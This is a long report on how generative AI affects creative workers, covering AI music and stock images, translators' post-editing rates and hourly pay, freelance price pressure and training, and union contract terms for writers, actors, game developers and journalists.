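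People who switch to Deezer may have heard more AI music than they realise. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But one track in a library of hundreds is enough to count, so the 57% doesn't mean that AI music has replaced much human music.

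Listening is growing much more slowly than the supply of new songs. *Latin and country surge in the US* (Sherman, 2026) reports that global streams rose 12%, from 2.5 trillion in the first half of 2025 to 2.8 trillion in the first half of 2026. If human uploads had stayed level while AI's share rose from 10% to 50%, total uploads would have grown by 80%. The average new song therefore has a smaller audience, but this needn't hurt human musicians if nearly all the extra songs go unheard. The extra songs would hurt them much more if streaming services began recommending AI songs as readily as human ones.

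### Do buyers gain more than creators lose?

By a rough calculation from the stock image study's estimates, a market where 100 new human-made pictures used to sell each month now sells 148 new pictures, of which 68 are human-made and 80 AI-generated. Of the AI sales, 32 replaced human ones and 48 were extra. The photographers' loss of 32 sales is a gain for the AI sellers, who receive the same payment. Buyers gain from the 48 extra sales and from any of the other 100 pictures that suit them better than what they would have bought before.

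On these numbers, the market as a whole probably gained, but the gains and losses fall on different people, and nobody compensates the photographers. The extra sales also don't prove that all the extra production was worthwhile. An AI seller profits as much from taking someone else's sale as from making a new one, so sellers may keep adding pictures long after buyers have stopped benefiting. In the book market, tripling the number of releases increased readers' surplus by at most 7%, which suggests how small the benefit can become.

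Websites can keep much of the gain from AI work while reducing the harm to human creators. Labels and filters let people who want human work find it without stopping others from choosing AI. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for AI and human work, and limits on mass uploads. Pixiv restricted mass uploads in May 2023. Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of 2026, and said in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud or not played for six months.

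A bigger concern is that people will make less new work. Uploads of human-made pictures fell by about 20% on the stock image site and 10% on Pixiv, although authors produced about as many books without AI as before. Buyers may not miss the pictures that stock photographers stopped making, because the sellers who left seem to have been the weaker ones. But beginners' pictures are usually weak, and there is no way to tell from the study which of those sellers would have improved. Goldberg and Lam also warn that a lasting decline would leave AI companies with less original work to train their models on.

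Creators who stay may also put less effort into each piece. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which professional illustrators worked with AI. The AI helped them improve a picture quickly at first, but further effort brought much smaller gains, and a significant number settled for a weaker final picture to save time. Upload counts would not show this loss of quality, because the illustrator still delivers a picture.

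## What happens to the pay and content of the work that remains?

Many creative workers who keep their clients now correct machine drafts instead of making the work themselves, usually at a lower price per piece. Whether they earn less per hour depends on how much time the drafts save. Translators have done this the longest, because machine translation was widely used years before ChatGPT. Google Translate launched in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010, and neural machine translation, a more accurate technique, arrived around 2016.

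### How a translation becomes a correction job

A translation agency traditionally pays a freelancer a fixed rate per word of the original text. In post-editing, the agency runs the text through translation software first and pays the freelancer a lower rate to correct the draft.

Agencies can pay far less for post-editing than for translation. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English to Czech, said that one big agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in that field cut their rates per word by about half.

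For *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024. Agencies paid them about €0.10 a word on average for translation and about 40% less for post-editing. Most agencies also took discounts for sentences that resembled ones already translated.

Before adjusting for inflation, the agencies' rate for ordinary translation had hardly changed since 2018. Much of the loss in pay happens when jobs move from translation to lower-paid post-editing, so a survey of that rate alone would miss it. Among freelancers who reported how much post-editing they did, it made up 27% of their workload on average. If it also makes up 27% of the words they handle, they earn about €0.089 a word from agencies, 11% less than if all their work were translation.

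### Hourly pay at different correction speeds

A translator who produces 300 words an hour from scratch at €0.10 a word earns €30 an hour. The speeds in this table are assumptions, but the discounts match the Belgian average, the legal translator's account and Čermoch's subtitles.

| Words corrected per hour | 40% discount (€0.06 a word) | 50% discount (€0.05) | 70% discount (€0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
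| 250 | €15.00 | €12.50 | €7.50 |
| 300 | €18 | €15 | €9 |
| 400 | €24 | €20 | €12 |
| 500 | €30 | €25 | €15 |
| 600 | €36 | €30 | €18 |
| 1,000 | €60 | €50 | €30 |

To earn as much per hour as before, a translator has to work 1.67 times as fast after a 40% rate cut (1 ÷ 0.6) and 3.3 times as fast after a 70% cut (1 ÷ 0.3).

Some translators doubt that correcting a machine draft is faster than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means reading the original and the draft side by side, and called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work". A careless post-editor can work much faster, so the rate rewards letting errors through.

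Paying by the word also makes the freelancer bear the cost of a bad draft. Suppose a post-editor is paid €0.06 a word for two manuals of 3,000 words each. The first has a good draft and takes four hours at 750 words an hour, while the second has a poor draft and takes ten hours at 300. The post-editor earns €360 for 14 hours, or €25.71 an hour. The average of the two speeds, 525 words an hour, would suggest €31.50, which is too high because the poor draft takes up more of the working time.

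An hourly rate would pass that cost back to the agency. Of the 81 Belgian respondents who named the best way to charge for post-editing, 59 chose an hourly rate. But they reported only nine agencies that paid by the hour and 63 that paid per word of the original text.

Even a translator who reaches the break-even speed can lose income. Translating 12,000 words at 300 an hour takes 40 hours and pays €1,200. Correcting the same number of words at 500 an hour takes 24 hours and pays €720. The hourly rate is still €30, but the translator has to find another 8,000 words to correct to earn the same €1,200 a week.

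In a 2024 survey of 381 members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), 78 mentioned a lack of work, according to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026). Only a quarter of respondents thought their pay was fair for their experience.

Rates may also keep falling after the first cut. One translator told CIOL, the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists, that their main agency had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and was now asking for another cut. This is only one translator's comment, and the Belgian figures are from 2024, so neither shows what the average post-editor earns now.

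### Fewer translators than expected

In a 2025 study, the Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people took up Google Translate more quickly. Frey estimates that this uptake prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs nationwide between 2010 and 2023.

Places with higher uptake of Google Translate might have differed in other ways that affected translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable to isolate differences in uptake that should have no other connection to translators' jobs. They also checked for effects where none should exist (placebo tests). The result held up. But translators often work for clients in other cities, and comparing places can't easily capture the loss of that work.

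The 28,000 jobs are mostly expected new jobs that were never created. According to Michigan Public (2024), official figures showed the number of American translators and interpreters rising by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, largely because of globalisation. The Financial Times dates the slowdown much earlier, to around 2010, but its figures exclude freelancers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

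By 2026, slower growth had turned into decline. The Financial Times reported that translators' share of American employment was almost 20% below its peak and that their typical wage was, for the first time, consistently below the economy-wide average. Its comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

The type of text matters too. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* used Google's switch to neural translation as a natural experiment on a large freelance platform. Translation jobs fell considerably in the languages the new system covered, and fell more for standardised texts than for creative ones. This is evidence that cheap machine output can replace paid language work. But the switch came years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how well creative translation withstands today's models.

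### Are clients choosing more by price?

Even freelancers who never post-edit could lose pay through commoditisation, in which buyers come to treat workers as interchangeable and choose more by price than by skill. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for commoditisation among 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

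They built a statistical model that predicted how much work each freelancer would win in each quarter. It used four kinds of information:

- how freelancers describe themselves
- their education, past jobs and portfolio
- their reputation on Upwork
- their posted hourly rate

The first three kinds are the skill signals. To measure how much each kind contributed, Siddiq and Zhang ran the model with every possible combination of the four and averaged how much the prediction changed when they added that kind. This average is called a Shapley value. A translator's client reviews have a positive Shapley value if adding them raises the prediction on average.

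Siddiq and Zhang then used difference-in-differences to compare how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed kinds of work. In the most exposed categories, all types of translation, the weight of skill signals fell by about 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, and the weight of price rose by about 1.1%. In the final year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

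These percentages are easy to over-interpret because the four contributions have to add up to the predicted amount of work. Work in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%, so most of the fall in the skill signals follows automatically. Siddiq and Zhang point this out, and regard the rise in price as the more important result.

But that rise is also ambiguous, because price can contribute negatively to the prediction. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates tended to win more contracts, so a translator's low rate could lower the prediction. If it later lowered the prediction less, the study would record a rise in the weight of price, even though price had become less useful for predicting who got work.

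A second test, which is easier to interpret, compares how much ground the more expensive half of freelancers lost to the cheaper half in exposed categories and in other categories. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the gap between the two halves narrowed by an extra 3.2% in the most exposed categories, which could be chance. In the final year it narrowed by an extra 7.9%, which was statistically significant. The lead of freelancers with strong skill signals over those with weak ones also shrank, by an extra 6.2% overall and 10.3% in the final year.

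Siddiq and Zhang took the profiles from a single snapshot in March 2026. They could reconstruct each freelancer's past reputation from dated reviews, but they had to assume that descriptions, credentials and rates had not changed since 2021. Someone who halved their rate in 2024 therefore counts as cheap for the whole period. They found that rates were fairly stable, but people who had closed their accounts are missing from the data.

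The study also covers every kind of freelance work on Upwork, including accounting and programming, and has no separate result for creative work. It counts contracts rather than earnings, so it can't show how far pay fell. It is moderate evidence that clients in exposed fields have begun to favour cheaper freelancers, and it fits Hui and colleagues' finding that experience gave little protection.

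### "I can do this with AI, too"

Clients can push a price down just by saying they could use AI instead. Israt Jahan, one of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, said that clients offer less for a project and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." The threat works if both sides believe it, whether or not the client could produce something usable.

Sajjad Hossain said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. Designers now charge $1 to $3. Hossain blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template websites such as Canva.

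The study calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". They each use AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the work looks easier and its price falls. This mechanism is plausible, but the interviews don't show how common it is. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, 25 were students, and none said that using AI had lowered their own prices.

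A lower price can still mean higher hourly pay. As with post-editing, a designer who charges $2 for a logo instead of $5 earns more per hour if AI cuts the time per logo to less than two-fifths of what it was. But the designer needs two and a half times as many customers to earn the same total.

### Repairing AI drafts

Outside translation, the names and prices of the new tasks are less settled. Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer in the Bangladeshi study, said that many clients generate an idea with AI and send it as the brief, which she then has to redo. An illustrator might similarly receive a generated picture of a fox in a raincoat and have to redraw it so that the coat has the same number of buttons on every page. The client may think most of the work is done, but the illustrator has to start again and has lost the chance to suggest a better design.

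The remaining work can be the hardest part. Faisal Chowdhury, a web developer, said clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. A developer paid only for the missing 30% would be badly underpaid if they first had to understand and repair the other 70%.

In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers in general are moving from making things to checking them. Clients generate a draft with AI, notice that it sounds like AI or has mistakes, and hire someone to fix it for less than they used to pay for original work. Rajpal also cites research in which people paid workers less for using AI even when the work was equally good. A buyer may think a corrected draft took little effort, even when finding a mistake in fluent text took longer than writing the passage from scratch would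 have.

The content of the job changes along with the pay. Čermoch told the Financial Times that post-editing "loses all the parts that I love about it". In Harford's terms, he is closer to the inventory clerk than the accounting clerk, because the software took over the skilled part of his work. The people who sorted thousands of generated clips for Coca-Cola and McDonald's did the same kind of task with more resources, and they still needed a trained eye to choose the shot.

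Correcting machine translations may also reduce the need for translators. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that every post-edited sentence pairs a machine's error with a human's solution, which makes it valuable training data. Translators rarely get paid extra for this data. If their corrections improve the software, the next draft needs less correction, and the agency can argue for a bigger discount.

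Rajpal expects AI to take over the checking too, leaving freelancers who have spent years repairing its output without their old skill or a new one. The first part of this prediction has some support, as the Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping the human check on translations because they are increasingly satisfied with the machine's output.

### Who gains from using AI?

AI makes some workers faster. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Mehedi Hasan Limon, who runs a small digital marketing agency in Bangladesh, uses Gemini and ChatGPT every day and says work now takes much less time.

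The rate per word determines who benefits from the time saved. A translator who saves 40% of the time and accepts a 40% discount, as on the average Belgian post-editing job, earns as much per hour as before, and the agency or its client gets the whole gain. At the full rate of €0.10 a word, the same saving would raise the translator's hourly pay from €30 to €50.

Some translators keep the gain from machine translation. In Girletti and Lefer's survey, about four in ten said they had at least occasionally used it without telling the client and charged the normal rate, although only 12% did so often or always. This is the most profitable form of augmentation for the worker, but it lasts only while clients don't know or don't mind. It could also breach a contract that forbids putting confidential text into outside software.

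Finding clients directly is a more open way to protect income. Belgian translators earned about €0.12 a word from direct clients, a fifth more than from agencies, so a translator who switched from agencies to direct clients could earn the same money from 17% less work. Hebblethwaite, head of membership at the Chartered Institute of Linguists, says many members have kept up their income this way despite having less work. In the ITI survey, translators with more direct clients were also more satisfied. But the best translators may find direct clients most easily, so this might work less well for others. Belgian translators' average direct rate had also fallen, from €0.13 in 2018.

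Specialising is another common response. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 and found that specialisation and further training were the most popular strategies for staying in work. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports continuing demand for excellent translators at the expensive end of the market, and healthy employment in language technology.

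Specialising doesn't necessarily protect translators from AI. Legal translation was the most common speciality in the Belgian survey, yet it scores 0.80 for AI exposure in Siddiq and Zhang's data, as high as any category on Upwork. A law firm may still want a qualified person to take responsibility for a contract, which an exposure score doesn't measure. That need gives less protection to translators of routine legal letters.

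Chin and colleagues found bigger AI-related projects on Upwork. These also help freelancers who need more hours, but not those who want a higher hourly rate.

### Who learns the craft?

Beginners used to learn translation partly by working on simple texts, which clients would pay them to translate despite their inexperience. AI handles these texts best. When a free AI draft is better than a beginner's, someone other than the client has to pay for the beginner's practice, and an agency that does so may lose the trained translator to a competitor.

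There is some evidence that training is already suffering. Of the 48 Quebec translators who said they could supervise a student placement, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI and another ten were less willing. Eighteen were as willing as before and seven were more willing. Quebec's professional association accepts a degree for certification only if it includes a placement, so even a modest shortage of supervisors could delay certification. But 48 people are too few to give a reliable figure for the profession.

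Bowker and Rodrigues also report falling enrolment on Canadian translation courses and an ageing workforce. In their survey, 29.4% of respondents were thinking of leaving because of AI. Only around 6% of the association's members completed the survey, and about half of those who did had at least 21 years' experience, so the share among all members could be quite different. Recent graduates might also avoid the profession because of what older translators say about it, before AI has taken any particular job.

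Deskilling can mean that a job requires less skill or that the people doing it lose skills they had. Translators' own accounts support the first, including reports in the Financial Times that experienced translators refuse post-editing and less experienced ones replace them. Rajpal's argument depends on the second, that a writer who only corrects drafts gets worse at writing. This is reasonable, since most skills fade without practice, but neither Rajpal nor the surveys tested the same workers' unaided writing or translation before and after they switched to correcting.

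Beginners may also learn from correcting drafts. A student who has to explain why a fluent sentence is wrong may learn more than one who translates another routine text, such as a washing-machine manual. But a teacher would have to check the corrections, and an agency paying €0.06 a word has little reason to provide one. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest subsidising wages for placements and using simulated translation bureaus, in which students run a translation business as part of their course.

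The fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs makes the worry more credible, but it doesn't show whether there will be too few skilled translators or illustrators in ten years, because demand for them may fall just as fast. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* proposes a more immediate test for freelance work, which is to track the share of jobs that go to new accounts. If that share holds steady as total postings fall, the profession is shrinking but people can still enter it, whereas if it collapses, today's experts may have few successors.

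## What have unions won, and does it stop replacement?

Since 2023, unions for American writers, actors, game developers and journalists have won contract terms that restrict how employers use AI. Most of them make replacing a worker slower or more expensive, but only a few oblige an employer to keep paying a person.

### Six kinds of contract term

Performers' contracts treat digital replicas and synthetic performers differently. A digital replica is an AI copy of a particular performer's face, body or voice, while a synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that doesn't copy any particular performer.

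Suppose a games company pays a narrator $60,000 a year and could generate the same narration with AI for $10,000, including the cost of checking it. The table shows how six common kinds of contract term would affect the company if it wanted to save the $50,000 difference.

| Kind of term | What the company must do | Does the narrator keep the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Get permission to copy the narrator's voice | No, if a synthetic voice will do |
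| Pay for reuse | Pay whenever it uses the copy | No, for the same reason |
| Notice | Tell the union 60 days ahead and discuss the plan | No, but the delay costs about $8,200 in lost savings |
| Severance | Pay four weeks' wages | No, but this costs about $4,600 |
| Limit on use | Pay a fee for using AI, or justify it | It depends on the fee or the test |
| Staffing minimum | Employ a set number of narrators | Yes, as long as the company keeps making games |

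Notice and severance together cost about $12,800, roughly a quarter of what the company saves in the first year. A fee equal to the narrator's pay would raise the cost of AI to $70,000, so the company would no longer gain by switching.

Consent rights are most useful to performers whom audiences recognise. A company that wants a famous actor's voice can't substitute a generic synthetic one, so the actor can refuse or name a price. A narrator whom nobody recognises has much less bargaining power, because the company can use a synthetic voice instead.

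### The writers' rules on AI drafts

Hollywood's writers belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), the studios' negotiating body. The writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days and ended with the guild's first rules on generative AI. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the main ones:

- AI is not a writer, so its output can't count as "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce.
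- If a company gives a writer unpublished AI text to work on, that text can't reduce the writer's pay or credit.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.
- The company must tell the writer if any material it hands over contains AI text.

The rule on pay and credit prevents the kind of discount that translators accept for post-editing. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could generate a draft, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and save $60,000. Under the rule, the writer counts as the script's first writer and gets the full $100,000. The studio might still save time, but it has little financial reason to generate the draft.

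The rule applies only to AI text that nobody has published or used before, so it may not help a writer hired to adapt an AI-written novel already on sale.

None of these rules prohibits a studio from generating a script with AI and hiring no writer. Weak copyright protection for AI output probably discourages this more than the contract does. The rules also can't stop a studio from preferring writers who volunteer to use AI, because writers who don't get a job rarely learn why.

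### What the 2026 agreement added

The writers' current contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It keeps the 2023 rules and adds one on AI training. The contract text (WGA, 2026) requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside firm a licence to train certain AI systems on writers' scripts. The guild can then request a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

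The guild can therefore ask for a share of the money, but the clause doesn't entitle writers to one. The guild's web page on AI describes the requirement less precisely, as written notice "including any remuneration for writers", which a reader could easily mistake for a promise of payment. The WGA summary of the deal is closer to the contract and includes a warning that the contract's wording prevails if the two differ.

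The notice requirement is narrow. It covers only licences that a studio grants to an unaffiliated firm, for some compensation, to train a commercially available, public-facing system that creates new output. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to give this notice, even though it could replace writers more directly with that model. The clause also sets no deadline, so the guild might hear about a licence only after the studio has signed it.

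The guild can also ask each company for a meeting at least twice a year about how the company uses AI, and it keeps its right under American labour law to request relevant information. The guild has met individually with every major studio, according to its magazine, Written By.

Neither contract settles whether training on scripts without permission is legal. In 2023 both sides reserved their rights, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The guild has since supported several copyright lawsuits over AI training.

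### A staffing rule that software can't satisfy

The writers' strongest protection against replacement is a minimum staffing rule that doesn't mention AI. For certain television series, a studio must employ at least two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. Each must get 20 consecutive weeks of work, or the whole production period if that is shorter. The contract doesn't count AI as a writer, so a studio can't use it to fill either position.

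A studio that thought AI could handle every late dialogue change would still have to pay for up to 40 weeks of writers' time, so it would save little by giving the work to AI.

The 2023 version of the rule covered a show only if its writers had finished working together before production began, so a short overlap could exempt it. For writers' rooms that open from January 2027, the rule will also cover shows where the two stages overlap by up to three weeks.

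The rule still leaves out a lot of work. It covers single-camera series made for pay television and high-budget subscription streaming, and only if they are produced entirely in the United States or Canada. It doesn't apply to feature films. A staffing minimum also can't protect writers whose shows never get made. In its summary of the deal, the guild says the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs and strained its health fund.

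That strain influenced what the guild bargained for. The guild says the health fund was a key focus of the 2026 negotiations, and it expects the deal to add at least $321 million in contributions to the fund over four years. When a union uses most of its bargaining power on healthcare, it has less to use on AI.

### Digital replicas of actors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won its first film and television rules on digital replicas after its 2023 strike. The new contract, which began in July 2026, closes several gaps in those rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

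One gap was that studios can now build a replica of an actor from footage they have already shot, without a scan. The new contract makes clear that these "no scan" replicas get the same protection as scanned ones.

Another change concerned pay. When a producer used an existing replica of an actor, such as one the actor had made, the old contract required consent but set no minimum fee. The producer must now pay at least the union's minimum rate for a day's acting. The actor also gets residuals, the payments for later showings, if a live performance would have earned them.

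Consent rules have also become stricter. The old contract let a producer use an actor's replica to translate a performance into another language without asking. For productions that start filming from July 2027, the producer will need the actor's permission. This protects the original actor, but not the voice actor who would otherwise have dubbed the performance. If an American star agrees to an AI-generated Portuguese version, a Brazilian voice actor may lose the job without any say.

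A producer who wants to scan an actor must now have an "articulable business reason", but only has to share it if the actor asks. Producers must also limit access to replicas and may not use a child's replica to depict nudity or simulated sex.

During a strike, producers can't use an actor's replica in situations where they would need consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio might have kept filming with replicas of striking actors. But the rule covers only replicas, not synthetic performers.

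### "Significant additional value"

Synthetic performers became a major concern in 2025, when a company publicised an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood. A synthetic performer isn't a copy of any particular actor, so no actor can refuse consent or demand a fee, and the union needed a different kind of rule.

The 2026 contract begins with a principle "strongly favoring human performances". Producers agree that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain with it on a fixed schedule.

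The union can take a producer to arbitration for breaking the "do not intend" promise, although the wording sounds weak. An arbitrator, a neutral outsider whose decision both sides agree to accept, could award more than a human actor would have earned in the role.

According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the contract requires a synthetic performer to add "significant additional value" beyond what the production could get from either a human actor or a human actor's digital replica, but it doesn't define the phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the comparison with a replica narrows the use of synthetics considerably. If a stunt is too dangerous for an actor, for example, the producer would have to explain why it couldn't use a replica of an actor, who would be paid.

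A producer might argue that a cheaper performer adds value by freeing up money for better effects. The contract's test is value to the production, which sounds more like quality than cost, but an arbitrator might have to decide whether to accept that argument.

The contract's definition of a synthetic performer leaves another gap. It covers only characters that give a clear impression of being a real performer and aren't voiced by a real person. A producer could generate a character's face and body, hire a voice actor and argue that the result isn't a synthetic performer, even though it replaces someone who might have played the role on screen.

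The contract is weakest for micro dramas like those in which AI has replaced Chinese actors. If a major American studio starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for actors who negotiate their own contracts.

### The fee that studios rejected

TheWrap reports that SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". Any production that used a synthetic performer would have had to pay the union what a human actor would have earned for the role. Two studio sources said the AMPTP would not consider this because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

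The fee and the arbitration system would affect a producer's decision differently. If an actor would cost $50,000 for a role and a synthetic performer $10,000, the producer would save $40,000 by using the synthetic performer. The fee would raise the synthetic performer's cost to $60,000, eliminating the saving.

Under the actual contract, the producer has to guess the chance of losing at arbitration. The table shows how high that chance must be before the synthetic performer is no longer worthwhile.

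| | Damages equal the actor's pay | Damages are twice the actor's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining costs nothing | 80% | 40% |
| Bargaining costs $15,000 | 50% | 25% |

Damages and delay therefore matter as much as the definition of "value". If arbitrators award only an actor's normal pay, a producer with an even chance of losing could still save money on average. Larger awards would make the risk much less attractive.

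Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule. The delay probably protects an actor hired for one day at $1,300 well, because no producer would spend a month arguing to save so little. It offers less protection if a producer wants to replace 50 such actors at once and can make the same argument for all of them.

Crabtree-Ireland also sees the vague wording as an advantage. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent," he told TheWrap, since a company can't know what an arbitrator will decide. The deterrent should work best on cautious studios with expensive productions. But the union faces the same uncertainty and may avoid a doubtful case for fear of setting a bad precedent.

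### The actors' vote

In June 2026, 91.42% of the SAG-AFTRA members who voted approved the contract, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. So only about 18% of eligible members voted for it, and fewer than 2% voted against it. Turnout was about twice as high after the 2023 strike, at 38%, but a smaller share of voters, 78%, approved that contract.

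The low turnout makes the 91% approval weak evidence that most actors think the AI rules are strong enough, but it doesn't necessarily mean that members were unhappy. The Associated Press report *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) described the negotiations as free of drama and the result as widely expected, and people have little reason to vote when they already know the outcome.

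Media City Groove reports that some members objected to the contract's length. It lasts until June 2030, a year longer than usual. AI may change a lot in that time, since ChatGPT had not yet come out four years before the contract began. A rule that refers to "value" rather than to particular technology may stay relevant longer than a more specific one, but the union will have to wait until 2030 to renegotiate the rest.

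### Games, cartoons and commercials

Video game performers went on strike for almost 11 months from July 2024, largely because of AI. The agreement that ended the strike raised pay by more than 24% and required transparency, consent and compensation for digital replicas, according to Michigan Public. Some performers had worried that AI could replace their work altogether, and requiring consent for replicas can't prevent that.

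A dispute during the strike showed how consent can protect one performer while others lose work. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's agreement. SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint because other actors had been imitating that voice in games and the company had not bargained over replacing them.

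Voice actors in television animation approved new four-year contracts in October 2026. About 94.5% of votes were in favour, and pay will rise by 12.6% over the term (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). Before the vote, Lang (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the contracts include the AI improvements from the live-action deal and keep some terms written for animation. Animation probably needs its own terms because a cartoon dog doesn't look like a real performer, so the live-action definition of a synthetic performer would be hard to apply.

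Commercials have their own contract, agreed in 2025. Producers must give 48 hours' notice before a performer provides services for a digital replica, or less if they hire the performer at shorter notice, according to DLA Piper (2025). That gives performers enough time to read a contract, but probably not to find other work if they refuse. SAG-AFTRA's *Member Message Commercials Contracts MOA* describes the deal as the first to restrict the use of performers' work to train AI. TheWrap's account suggests that something like the Tilly Tax will discourage synthetic performers in commercials, so advertising may try out the fee that film studios rejected.

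### Refusing to be scanned in Britain

Equity, the British performers' union, has tried to win AI protections by threatening to withhold the digital scans that producers need to make replicas. In December 2025 it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set. Turnout was 75%, and 99% of voters said yes.

This was an indicative ballot, which measures support but doesn't authorise industrial action. Members who refused to be scanned based on this ballot alone would not have had the legal protection that a formal ballot can provide. The result mainly strengthened Equity's position in its talks with Pact, the trade body for British producers.

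A refusal to be scanned would work best against producers who need high-quality scans, for example to put an actor's face on a stunt double. It would do less against replicas made from existing footage, which the new American contract had to address, and nothing against synthetic performers.

### Blizzard's layoff terms

Performers usually work from one production to the next, but game developers often have permanent jobs, so their contracts focus more on layoffs. In September 2026, workers at Blizzard Entertainment, the Microsoft-owned maker of *World of Warcraft*, approved contracts covering nearly 1,900 people. Their union, CWA, says Blizzard must now discuss, evaluate and bargain over the use of AI at work.

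Laid-off workers get an extra four weeks' severance, however long they have worked there. For 14 months after the layoff announcement, they also have a right to return to open positions in any unionised part of the company.

The right to return helps most when a company cuts jobs and then starts hiring again. If Blizzard laid off ten artists and later wanted to hire three, some of the ten could claim those positions. But if AI had taken over all of the artists' work, there would be no positions to return to. The right discourages Blizzard from using AI as an excuse to swap experienced staff for cheaper newcomers, but it doesn't prevent AI from permanently replacing artists.

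Before these contracts, more than 60 Blizzard quality assurance workers, who test games for faults, already had one with AI rules, according to NABET-CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard*. Most of the other workers had spent two years negotiating. Grayson (2026), in *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract*, quotes one who accused the company of stalling, and two who said it resisted guaranteeing even long-standing perks.

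Job cuts continued during the negotiations. In July 2026 Microsoft announced plans to cut 3,200 jobs across its gaming division, affecting hundreds of union members. Neither CWA nor Grayson attributes these cuts to AI. If a company is cutting jobs anyway, severance and the right to return may matter more to its workers than a duty to discuss AI.

### The Politico ruling

The dispute at the news organisation Politico tested whether a union could enforce AI rules after an employer broke them. Politico's contract with about 260 journalists required the company to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools so that the union could bargain over them, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*. The contract also required AI-generated content to meet the same ethical and editorial standards as human reporting.

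The union challenged one product that published live AI summaries of political events, including the 2024 Democratic convention, and another that produced policy reports for paying subscribers. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* alleges that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide prohibits.

In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had launched two AI products, a report tool and live summaries, without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). In May 2026, NewsGuild announced that Politico had agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the live summaries. A notice rule thus led an employer to give up both products, though these accounts all come from the union side.

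However, the agreement came 21 months after the convention. In that time, a company could use a tool to win subscribers or replace it with a better one.

The ruling also depended on how Politico had introduced the tools. If an employer gives 60 days' notice, bargains honestly and has an editor check the output, it may be able to launch a similar product under the same contract. The human oversight rule would still preserve some editing work, but one editor might check summaries that several reporters would once have written.

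Other newspapers have similar disputes. The publisher McClatchy uses a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to rewrite its journalists' articles in different lengths and formats. Staff at the *Tacoma News Tribune* discovered this when a story about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar reappeared without its charm or its author's byline, according to a report quoted in Phillips's *AI, meet CBA*. Their union made AI a central issue in its contract campaign. In October 2026, staff at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* approved a three-year contract with new limits on AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*.

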